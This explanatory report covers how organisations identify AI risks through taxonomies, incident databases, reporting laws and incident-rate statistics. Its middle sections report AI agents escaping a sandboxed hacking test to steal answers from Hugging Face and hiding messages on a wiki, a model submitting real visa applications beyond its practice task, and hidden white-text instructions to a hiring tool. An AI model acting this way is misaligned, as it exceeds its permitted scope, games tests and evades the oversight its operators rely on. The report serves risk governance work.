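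For the ranking tool, a condition might be "If people made the hiring decisions in the training data, the tool may have learned their preferences." A data scientist can say whether people made those decisions, and the product owner knows whether employers will use the ranking to choose whom to interview, so neither has to be an expert on discrimination.

Often nobody will know the answer, because suppliers publish little about how they trained their models. Piorkowski and colleagues would still flag the risk, since there is no evidence against it, but they leave the final decision to the organisation. That seems the right default, because if missing documents counted in a product's favour, suppliers would do best to publish nothing.

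The questionnaires produce a list of *potential* risks, which people then review using open questions about users and affected people. Piorkowski and colleagues demonstrated this on one imagined product, a chatbot for a tourist attraction. They left out risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs and communities. The method also takes a lot of work. They used fourteen conditions for five risks. At that rate, MIT's 24 subdomains would need about 67 conditions, and most subdomains are broader than one of IBM's risks.

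### The list in the Code of Practice

A company can ignore MIT's categories without legal consequences, but companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit themselves to using its Appendix 1. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the appendix.

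The AI Office's appendix combines several ways of sorting:

| Part | What it contains | Example: a model that finds flaws in software |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | An attack on a hospital threatens public health and security |
| Nature of the risk | Three essential characteristics and six contributing ones, such as speed and irreversibility | Attacks could spread faster than hospitals can repair their software |
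| Sources of risk | 37 entries: what the model can do, what it tends to do, and the conditions of its release and use | The model's hacking skill, its access to tools, the number of its users |
| Specified risks | Four risks that every signatory must assess | Cyber offence |

A signatory uses the first three parts to decide which of its model's possible risks are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also include the four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For these four, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable.

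The essential characteristics limit which risks count as systemic. A risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The appendix lists discrimination among its examples and "discriminatory bias" among its sources of risk. But small, old models discriminate too, so a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and drop it. The company would be taking a chance, because the Commission, according to Help Net Security, named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four when it described the risks of large-scale harm that these providers must address.

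Unlike MIT's collection, the fixed part of the list lets a regulator object to a missing risk without proving that the risk was foreseeable. If a signatory's report doesn't cover loss of control, for example, the AI Office only has to point out the omission.

### Records that a computer can search

A provider with thirty high-risk products could soon have thousands of pages of risk documents in which one team writes "bias", another "unfairness" and a third "disparate impact". *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared vocabulary that software can process. An ontology defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The paper's AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides this structure for describing an AI system's use and its risks, and its Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) provides the terms to fill it in.

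In simplified form, part of a record for the ranking tool might look like this:

| Item | Relation | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool, version 4 | has the purpose | recruitment |
| Hiring records 2015–2023 | are a source of | low scores for employment gaps |
| Low scores for employment gaps | can lead to | wrongful rejection |
| Second recruiter | reduces | wrongful rejection |

If the company replaces the hiring records, it can search for every risk it had traced to the old ones. It can also list every risk in recruitment products that has no safeguard. An authority with files from forty companies could run the same searches on all of them, which would be impractical with forty differently worded reports. MIT's collection is a spreadsheet that a computer can open, but it doesn't define its terms and relations in this way.

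Golpayegani and colleagues designed the vocabularies while lawmakers were still changing the Act, and went through seven published versions of it. They later added both vocabularies to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, an existing community resource, so that a company can describe its duties under data protection law and the AI Act in the same terms. The European standards weren't finished, so the researchers relied partly on ISO standards, including ISO 31000, which defines risk differently from the Act. They chose to cover AI systems but not general-purpose models, and the software can find only what somebody has entered.

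### Overlap and disagreement

Categories overlap in most taxonomies. The employment-gap problem, for example, could go under unfair discrimination, unequal performance or lack of robustness. This does little harm while a company is looking for risks, because at worst it finds the same one three times. But if the company then estimates 200 wrongful rejections in each of the three categories and adds them up, it gets a total of 600 when there are only 200.

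Overlap also leads people to classify the same risk differently. A common measure of agreement between coders is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*,

where *Dₒ* is the disagreement observed and *Dₑ* the disagreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Abercrombie and colleagues used alpha to find unclear definitions while they were writing their taxonomy, with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. The annotators belonged to the group that wrote the categories, so even a high score would not show that outsiders could apply them consistently.

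Slattery and colleagues do report how often their two reviewers agreed on which documents to include. On a trial batch of 23 articles, they agreed on 21 (91%). Chance alone could produce agreement this high, because nearly all articles in such a search are irrelevant. Two people who each rejected 95% of articles at random would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), and their alpha would be close to zero. Both reviewers read a tenth of the full texts, and they agreed on all of these.

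One person assigned each risk to categories and discussed doubtful cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks into these categories. Until someone tests this, a regulator should be wary of comparing companies by the number of risks they report under each heading.

### Old lists and combined risks

Lists also go out of date. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives about 770 risk categories for the first version in August 2024 and more than 1,700 for December 2025, though the same page also says "over 1,600 risks". Not all of this growth comes from new dangers, since one of the documents added in December 2025 was a British government paper from 2023. The subdomains that Slattery and colleagues use to group the entries have changed much less, from 23 in August 2024 to 24 now.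 But the newest topics are still thinly covered. Only 7% of the repository's 74 documents discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, although companies now use AI agents in large teams.

A longer list would still not show how risks combine. Suppose the ranking company accepts the risk of unequal performance because recruiters read every application, and accepts the risk of overreliance because the tool ranks nine in ten qualified applicants correctly. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but each relies on the other risk being small. If careful recruiters catch four in five of the misranked applicants, 2% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, but if hurried recruiters catch only one in five, the figure is 8%.

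Risks can also combine across customers. Suppose an applicant deserves an interview at five employers, and each has an 8% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.08⁵, or about three in a million. But suppose all five use the same tool, which has a 10% chance of misranking the applicant everywhere, and each employer has an 80% chance of rejecting an applicant who is misranked. Each employer's error rate is still 8%, but the chance that all five reject the applicant is now 0.10 × 0.80⁵, or about 3%, which is ten thousand times higher. A company could fill in every row correctly for a single employer and miss this. Slattery and colleagues say that their repository does not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them.

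### A check on coverage

Taxonomies are still worth using despite these limits, as long as a company uses them to check its coverage and doesn't mistake them for a complete search. Leone de Castris claims only that a shared list helps organisations to identify "at least some" of their risks. Abercrombie and colleagues quote a United Nations advisory body that called a comprehensive list for all time a "fool's errand", but they still think a good list is worth making. A company can spot a blank row and fix that gap in an afternoon, though a completed row shows only that somebody looked there, not that they looked carefully.

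The coverage figures measure what published frameworks contain, not whether teams find more risks with a taxonomy than without one. A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same product but only one group the taxonomy, and have outsiders judge the scenarios without knowing which group wrote them. The taxonomy could well help inexperienced teams most, but it could also make people stop thinking of further risks once they reach the end of the list.

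Companies have a reason to stop there, because Slattery and colleagues suggest that an organisation can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it deals with each relevant subdomain. The organisation itself decides which subdomains are relevant, so a hurried company could write "we test regularly for bias" in one row, "we take security seriously" in the next, and "not applicable" in the other 22. An inspector can detect this quickly by replacing the product's name in the file with the name of a very different product, such as the tourist chatbot. If every sentence is still true, the company has not assessed its own tool.

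## How are incident databases used to find risks?

Assessors who run out of ideas while working through a taxonomy can look up what has already gone wrong elsewhere. Several public databases collect *incidents*, which are events in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and each database has some inclusion criteria of its own. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and computer security, where companies have long learned from each other's failures. For the ranking company, searching a database is also a legal precaution, because on Schuett's reading a risk counts as known once a public database has a relevant entry.

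### From a news report to an entry

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a woman who had let an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, record her first visit to a urologist. The scribe made up a claim that she was taking illegal drugs. In September the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, listed the story as Incident 1695.

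Anyone can submit a report like this, and an editor then decides what to do with it. The editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025). They don't have to prove the allegation, so the title of Incident 1695 includes the word "reportedly".

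For a story about the scribe, an editor could choose between four options:

- **A new incident.** Nobody had reported this patient's case before.
- **Another report of an old incident.** If a newspaper interviewed the same patient, its article would go under Incident 1695. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.
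- **A variant.** If the same scribe invented drug use for a second patient, the cause, the system and the kind of harm would all match the known incident.
- **An issue.** If a researcher showed that the scribe could invent drug use, but it hadn't yet done so for a real patient, the harm would still lie in the future.

Editors can find it difficult to decide whether to record one incident or many. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident or one for each family. The ranking tool's 200 wrongful rejections at one employer could likewise be one entry or 200.

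### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other large collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses software instead of volunteers to find cases.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment |
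| Events that could lead to harm | "Near harm" counts as an incident, future harm as an "issue" | "Hazards" |
| Sources | News, court documents and other public reports that people submit | News articles that software collects and groups into events |
| Size | Entry numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026 | Many thousands of entries |

The OECD defines a "hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which differs from the meaning in Guide 51. The two collections' definitions may converge, because the AI Incident Database's editors plan to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

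For finding risks, how a database collects incidents probably matters more than how it defines them. The OECD's monitor uses software, which can read far more news than a few editors can, so it is the better place to check whether something has ever happened. The AI Incident Database is easier to learn from, because a person has read each case and grouped the reports about it.

### Adding labels

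A list of 1,700 headlines is hard to search, so researchers label the incidents. For two of the labelling schemes in the AI Incident Database, people read the reports and assign the labels. One scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. The other, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, records what a system was for, which technology it used, and what went wrong technically. MIT labels incidents automatically, using the two taxonomies from its risk repository.

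Here is how the schemes might label the scribe:

| Scheme | Possible labels for Incident 1695 |
|---|---|
| CSET | Intangible harm: a false statement in a medical record |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: writing medical notes. Method: speech recognition and a language model (potential). Failure: a misheard word or an invented sentence (potential) |
| MIT domain taxonomy | False information, or lack of capability |
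| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by the AI system, unintentional, after release |

Annotators mark a fact as "potential" when the reports suggest it but don't establish it. They also save the passage they relied on, so that a later reader can upgrade or reject the label. Labeling is slow, and when Paeth and colleagues did their study, 214 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had labels for goals, methods and failures, so each scheme covered less than a third of the database. Clearer definitions reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it.

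MIT's classifier is much faster. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it uses a language model, Claude Sonnet, in two steps. First, the model reads all the reports about an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns the labels. Then it rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, such as physical harm and differential treatment. For this second step it gets only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short reason for each decision.

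Mylius spot-checked the results in April 2025. In roughly 20% of incidents, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points, and in a few the difference was much larger. Errors were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for harms that people can count. Ratings of hiring-tool incidents may therefore be less reliable, because discrimination is harder to quantify than a financial loss. If the ranking company found 40 recruitment incidents and the error rate were typical, about eight would have the wrong severity, so the company should also read the incidents rated as mild. Mylius called the trends in the data illustrative until a further study had tested the tool. Today's language models may well do better.

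The labels also show how selective the news is. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Only 2% of incidents happened before release, compared with 13% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues collected from the literature. Fraud is probably reported more often because victims usually notice it and the police announce arrests, while a wrongly rejected applicant may not learn of the error. These shares are a poor measure of how often each kind of harm occurs, because nobody knows how many uses of AI went well or how many harms went unreported.

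### Three recruitment cases

An assessor searches an incident database by purpose (such as recruitment), by technology (such as text ranking) and by harm (such as discrimination). The AI Incident Database has a "risk checklist" feature that retrieves incidents by the goals, methods and failures of the systems involved. Searching by technology is useful because it finds cases from other industries, and a tool that ranks loan applications could fail in the same way as one that ranks job applications.

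For each relevant case, the assessor writes down the chain of events from hazard to harm and checks whether their own system has the same links. Three well-known cases are relevant to the ranking tool.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not rule out bias from other terms, and Amazon abandoned the project. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

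The second case involves iTutorGroup, which hires online tutors. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant discovered this by applying twice with different dates of birth and getting an interview only with the later date. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

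The third is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose screening software many employers use. Mobley alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, and that it contributed to rejections from more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this.

| Case | Chain of events | Question for the ranking company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Skewed records → the tool learns a word that stands for a group → engineers remove the word → other words may do the same job | After we remove employment gaps, which other features predict membership of the group? |
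| iTutorGroup | Someone sets an age limit → the software applies it → no human sees the application | Can an employer add its own filters, and would we know? |
| Workday (alleged) | Many employers use one supplier → the same applicant gets a low score everywhere → dozens of rejections | How many employers does a typical applicant reach through our tool? |

The company had already thought of skewed records, so what it mainly learns from the Amazon case is not to trust an obvious fix. The iTutorGroup case adds a scenario missing from the company's list, in which a customer enters an age limit. The company's engineers had missed this because they were looking for patterns the tool might have learned. Such a limit could explain why, in an earlier example, the company found that applicants over 55 hardly ever got interviews.

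The company can also use the case to design a test, in which it sends pairs of applications that are identical except for the date of birth. If the fault affected one pair in fifty, the probability of seeing it at least once in 200 pairs would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

### What companies have to report

All these cases became public because someone complained or talked to a journalist. Compulsory reporting can add incidents that journalists never hear of, along with technical details that only the company has. But the reports go to an authority, which may not publish them.

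In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any *serious incident*, which means death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance covers incidents that a malfunction causes indirectly as well as directly. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. The draft gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example. The ranking company would first have to notice that 200 people at one employer had been wronged, and then decide whether that counts as a large scale.

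Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The report must include the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Assessors look for this information in incident databases but seldom find it. Signatories to the Code must also monitor public incident databases.

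California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, but New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

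The federal government had no such process before autumn 2026 and is still working on one. On 4 October President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report incidents. The head of the task force has said that it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the national standards were still in progress in mid-November.

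Three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The incident doesn't have to harm anyone. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The government processed none of them. The practices also cover near misses, but they exclude actions that an attacker caused, such as the ranking tool following an instruction that an applicant hid in white letters.

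### The Hugging Face breach

An event in the summer of 2026 tested most of these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and placed the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

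| Who learned of it | How | Did a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI | No |
| The European Commission | A notification from OpenAI | Probably, though lawyers see gaps |
| The state of California | OpenAI's public announcement | No, according to state officials |
| Other AI developers | Whatever OpenAI and outside investigators published | No |

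The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received OpenAI's notification (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. One gap is that the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model it had never released (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers such escapes.

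A California state official told lawmakers in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody was injured, which ruled out three of the four categories. Arnold and Llerena think the fourth is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available route to the answers without trying to deceive anyone. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the higher risk of catastrophe, since the damage was small. Arnold and Llerena point out that a state would need a detailed report to judge these conditions, but the law requires one only if they are met.

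The state's emergency office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because an authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But a threshold based on harm is better suited to responding to emergencies than to finding risks. This breach revealed a hazard, agents that can leave a closed test, before it had injured anyone. OpenAI itself later asked California to widen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

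GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also notes that even the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate but set limits on their work. Mission Local reports that they could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An assessor at another company can therefore learn a good deal about how the agents behaved, but much less about which controls should have stopped them.

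### What the databases miss

Incident databases cover only past events, and sometimes add them years later. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case of a police officer misusing a licence-plate reader, which a Kansas television station had reported in October 2022. A company that searched the database between those dates would have missed it. A new kind of system has no entries until it has harmed someone, so a search for incidents involving the newest models may return nothing when the risk is greatest.

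Language and geography also affect which incidents the database includes. Of the five latest cases on its front page in September 2026, four relied on reports in English and one on a report in German. Five cases are weak evidence, but a collection that depends on what its volunteers and editors read will probably miss a hiring scandal that only a Polish or Indonesian newspaper covered. A company that sells its tool across the EU could, with little effort, supplement the database with a few searches of the local press.

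Incident reports usually omit technical causes because journalists don't know them. Paeth and colleagues describe reports of car accidents that give no technical details, so editors can't tell one failure from another. The Amazon case is unusually informative because people who knew the project talked to Reuters. For most entries, the assessor has to guess the middle links of the chain and should mark them as guesses. Compulsory reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues expect some gaps to remain because companies may not have kept the relevant logs.

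Near misses are the largest gap in incident databases. The AI Incident Database accepts them, and one of its early entries concerns self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. But near misses seldom make the news, and the company involved may not notice them. TNW reported that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an abandoned German wiki for two months before outside researchers found them. Reporting deadlines help little in such cases, because companies can't report incidents they haven't detected.

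The ranking company can partly fill this gap with its own records. Whenever a second recruiter selects a qualified applicant whom the tool ranked near the bottom, the recruiter has corrected a mistake before it harmed anyone. If the company logs these cases along with the features of each application, it may find a pattern that no public database would show, such as employment gaps in thirty of fifty cases.

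## Can incident counts be turned into probabilities?

From fifty logged mistakes, the ranking company can learn where to look for a fault, but not how likely a mistake is. For that it would also need to know how many applications the tool handled and how many mistakes nobody caught. The same goes for public databases, where the number of incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × probability of harm per use × probability that someone records the harm

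*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred. A count by itself doesn't determine any of the three. The large employer receives 2,500 good applications a year from the group and wrongly rejects 8% of them. If one victim in 200 finds out and goes to the press, a database gains 2,500 × 0.08 × 0.005 = 1 entry. A tool that wrongly rejects only one of the 2,500 applicants also produces one entry if that applicant is sure to find out and go to the press.

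A rising count is just as ambiguous. Suppose the recorded incidents for some kind of AI system double in a year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 100 | 67 |
| Share of harms that someone records | 20% | 40% |
| Actual harms per million uses | 500 | 167 |
| Actual harms | 500 | 500 |

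A newspaper could truthfully write that reported incidents had doubled, even though the system harmed the same number of people in both years and each use became much safer. But if the share of harms recorded had fallen to 5% in the second year, the same 200 reports would mean 4,000 harms, or 1,333 per million uses.

A change in reporting rules alone can change the incident count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes how American regulators at first required companies to report any physical contact involving a self-driving car, even a scraped undercarriage. They raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so reports should fall even if the cars drive exactly as before.

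### What a clean record proves

Companies often have no incidents to count. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 uses without harm, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of harm per use is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a tool that ranks a million applications a year would still cause about 300 harms a year.

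The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed every harm. If it notices only one in five, 10,000 uses without a known harm give a bound of 0.15%. The uses may also not be independent. If the 10,000 applications were for 40 vacancies, and the tool's typical mistake is to misread a job advertisement and rank every applicant wrongly, the company has only 40 independent trials and the bound is 7.5%.

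Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its published figures show how much the length of a clean record matters. Up to June 2026, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries in three of these cities, and for each of the three Waymo reports a 100% reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (3/*n*), per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
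|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is good evidence that the cars are safer, but the one in Atlanta isn't good evidence by itself, because human drivers covering the same distance there would have had about two such crashes on average and none about 15% of the time.

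### When the count starts again

A clean record is evidence about the version of the system that produced it. When the ranking company retrains its tool, *p* may change, and the 10,000 clean uses were of the old version. If the company retrains every month and handles 10,000 applications in between, counting alone can never show that *p* is below 0.03% for the current version, even after ten clean years. Changes in who uses the tool or how they use it can also change *p*. A tool that worked well for office jobs may fail when a hospital uses it to hire nurses, or when applicants learn to hide text in white letters.

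The earlier record still applies after some changes. A new logo on the screen, for example, won't affect the ranking. But somebody has to show, usually with tests, that the old and new versions behave alike.

Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison, and that most of the miles are recent anyway because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the cars have affected road safety so far, but weaker for forecasting how safe the next version will be. Bryan Reimer of MIT makes much the same objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

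Incidents also have to be counted afresh when a system is used in new surroundings. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it couldn't be used to address the regulators' concern. Waymo said nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, so these events would not have raised its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

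### The denominator problem

Most AI companies and regulators have no measure of exposure comparable to Waymo's mileage. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The *denominator* is the exposure, and dividing the number of harms by it gives a rate.

Santoro uses hiring as one example. An estimated 99% of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applications, and most employers with such software rely on it for initial screening. But these figures cover employers, and calculating the rate of wrongful rejection requires the number of decisions that AI influenced. Employers don't have to disclose these decisions, suppliers don't report how many there are, and no authority counts them.

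In healthcare the difficulty is deciding what to count. Santoro considers three denominators. With invented figures for a hospital where AI contributed to 20 injuries in a year, they give very different rates:

| What the hospital counts | Number in a year | Injuries per million |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of an AI system, whether or not anyone reads it | 2,000,000 | 10 |
| Every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 100,000 | 200 |
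| Every patient encounter in which an AI system was active | 40,000 | 500 |

A supplier that could choose its own denominator would pick the first, which would make it look fifty times safer than the third would. Santoro finds fault with all of them. The problem with counting outputs is that hospitals can't trace an injury to one output among hundreds. Encounters are easy to count, but they include many in which AI played a trivial part. Decisions are probably the best choice, and hospitals could count them if their records marked which ones involved AI. Even then, the rate would not show that AI caused the injuries, because some of these patients would have come to harm without it. To show that, hospitals would have to compare them with similar patients whom clinicians treated without AI.

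Santoro also wants separate rates for different groups of people. If the large employer receives 50,000 applications a year in total, its 200 wrongful rejections are 0.4% of all applications but 8% of the good applications from the group, so a regulator who saw only the first figure might well drop the case.

### Driverless cars

The public can calculate a crash rate per driverless mile for Waymo but not for its competitors. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Santoro regards driverless cars as the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist, but that is true only of Waymo.

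According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That rate was 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate, from police records, insurance data and a telephone survey, that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If Waymo does this by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6. Waymo's advantage would then be smaller, but still 74%.

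Teoh and colleagues at IIHS independently checked the company's safety record and had more trouble counting crashes than miles. They started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, covering several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736. Finally, they read each description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 159, fewer than one in ten of the original records. Teoh and colleagues call this method unsustainable as the number of cars grows.

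Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both figures for San Francisco can be right, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and studied earlier years.

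People also disagree about which humans to compare the cars with. Waymo uses everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, because it wants to know how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are now. Jacobs objects that this may not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has used that stricter standard in its research on avoiding collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

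The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with whoever would otherwise drive those passengers, and many of those drivers would be professionals. For the ranking tool, the recruiters' error rate is also unknown, but an employer could measure it by giving the same applications to the tool and several recruiters.

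### Incidents in company filings

Companies listed on the stock exchange have to tell investors about important events, so their filings might include incidents that journalists missed. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how many publicly recorded incidents appear in these filings. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, mostly large technology firms. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following twelve months.

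| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without a clear description of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The last two rows, 97.7% of the incidents, are the "disclosure shadow" in the title. Most of the other 2.3% had cost the company a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought homes with the help of an algorithm.

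To check their search for misses, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents from the last two rows and found no overlooked disclosures. They put the upper bound on the miss rate at 7.2%, close to the 7.5% given by the 3/*n* rule. This bound is somewhat optimistic because they drew 20 incidents from each row, although the third row is far larger. For the third row alone, 20 checks with no misses are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14%, or about 39 incidents. Even at that rate, about 85% of all 307 incidents would remain undisclosed.

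The 1.3% figure can't be used in the formula as the share of harms that someone records, because the study started from incidents that were already public and couldn't count the harms that never became public. To measure that share, researchers would have to start from the companies' internal records and see how many cases reached a database. The study also doesn't show that any company broke the law, since companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and a serious harm to one person may not affect the share price. Chincholikar and Chawla left out press releases and company websites, where some firms may have described their incidents. They do establish that an assessor can't use securities filings to fill the gaps in an incident database.

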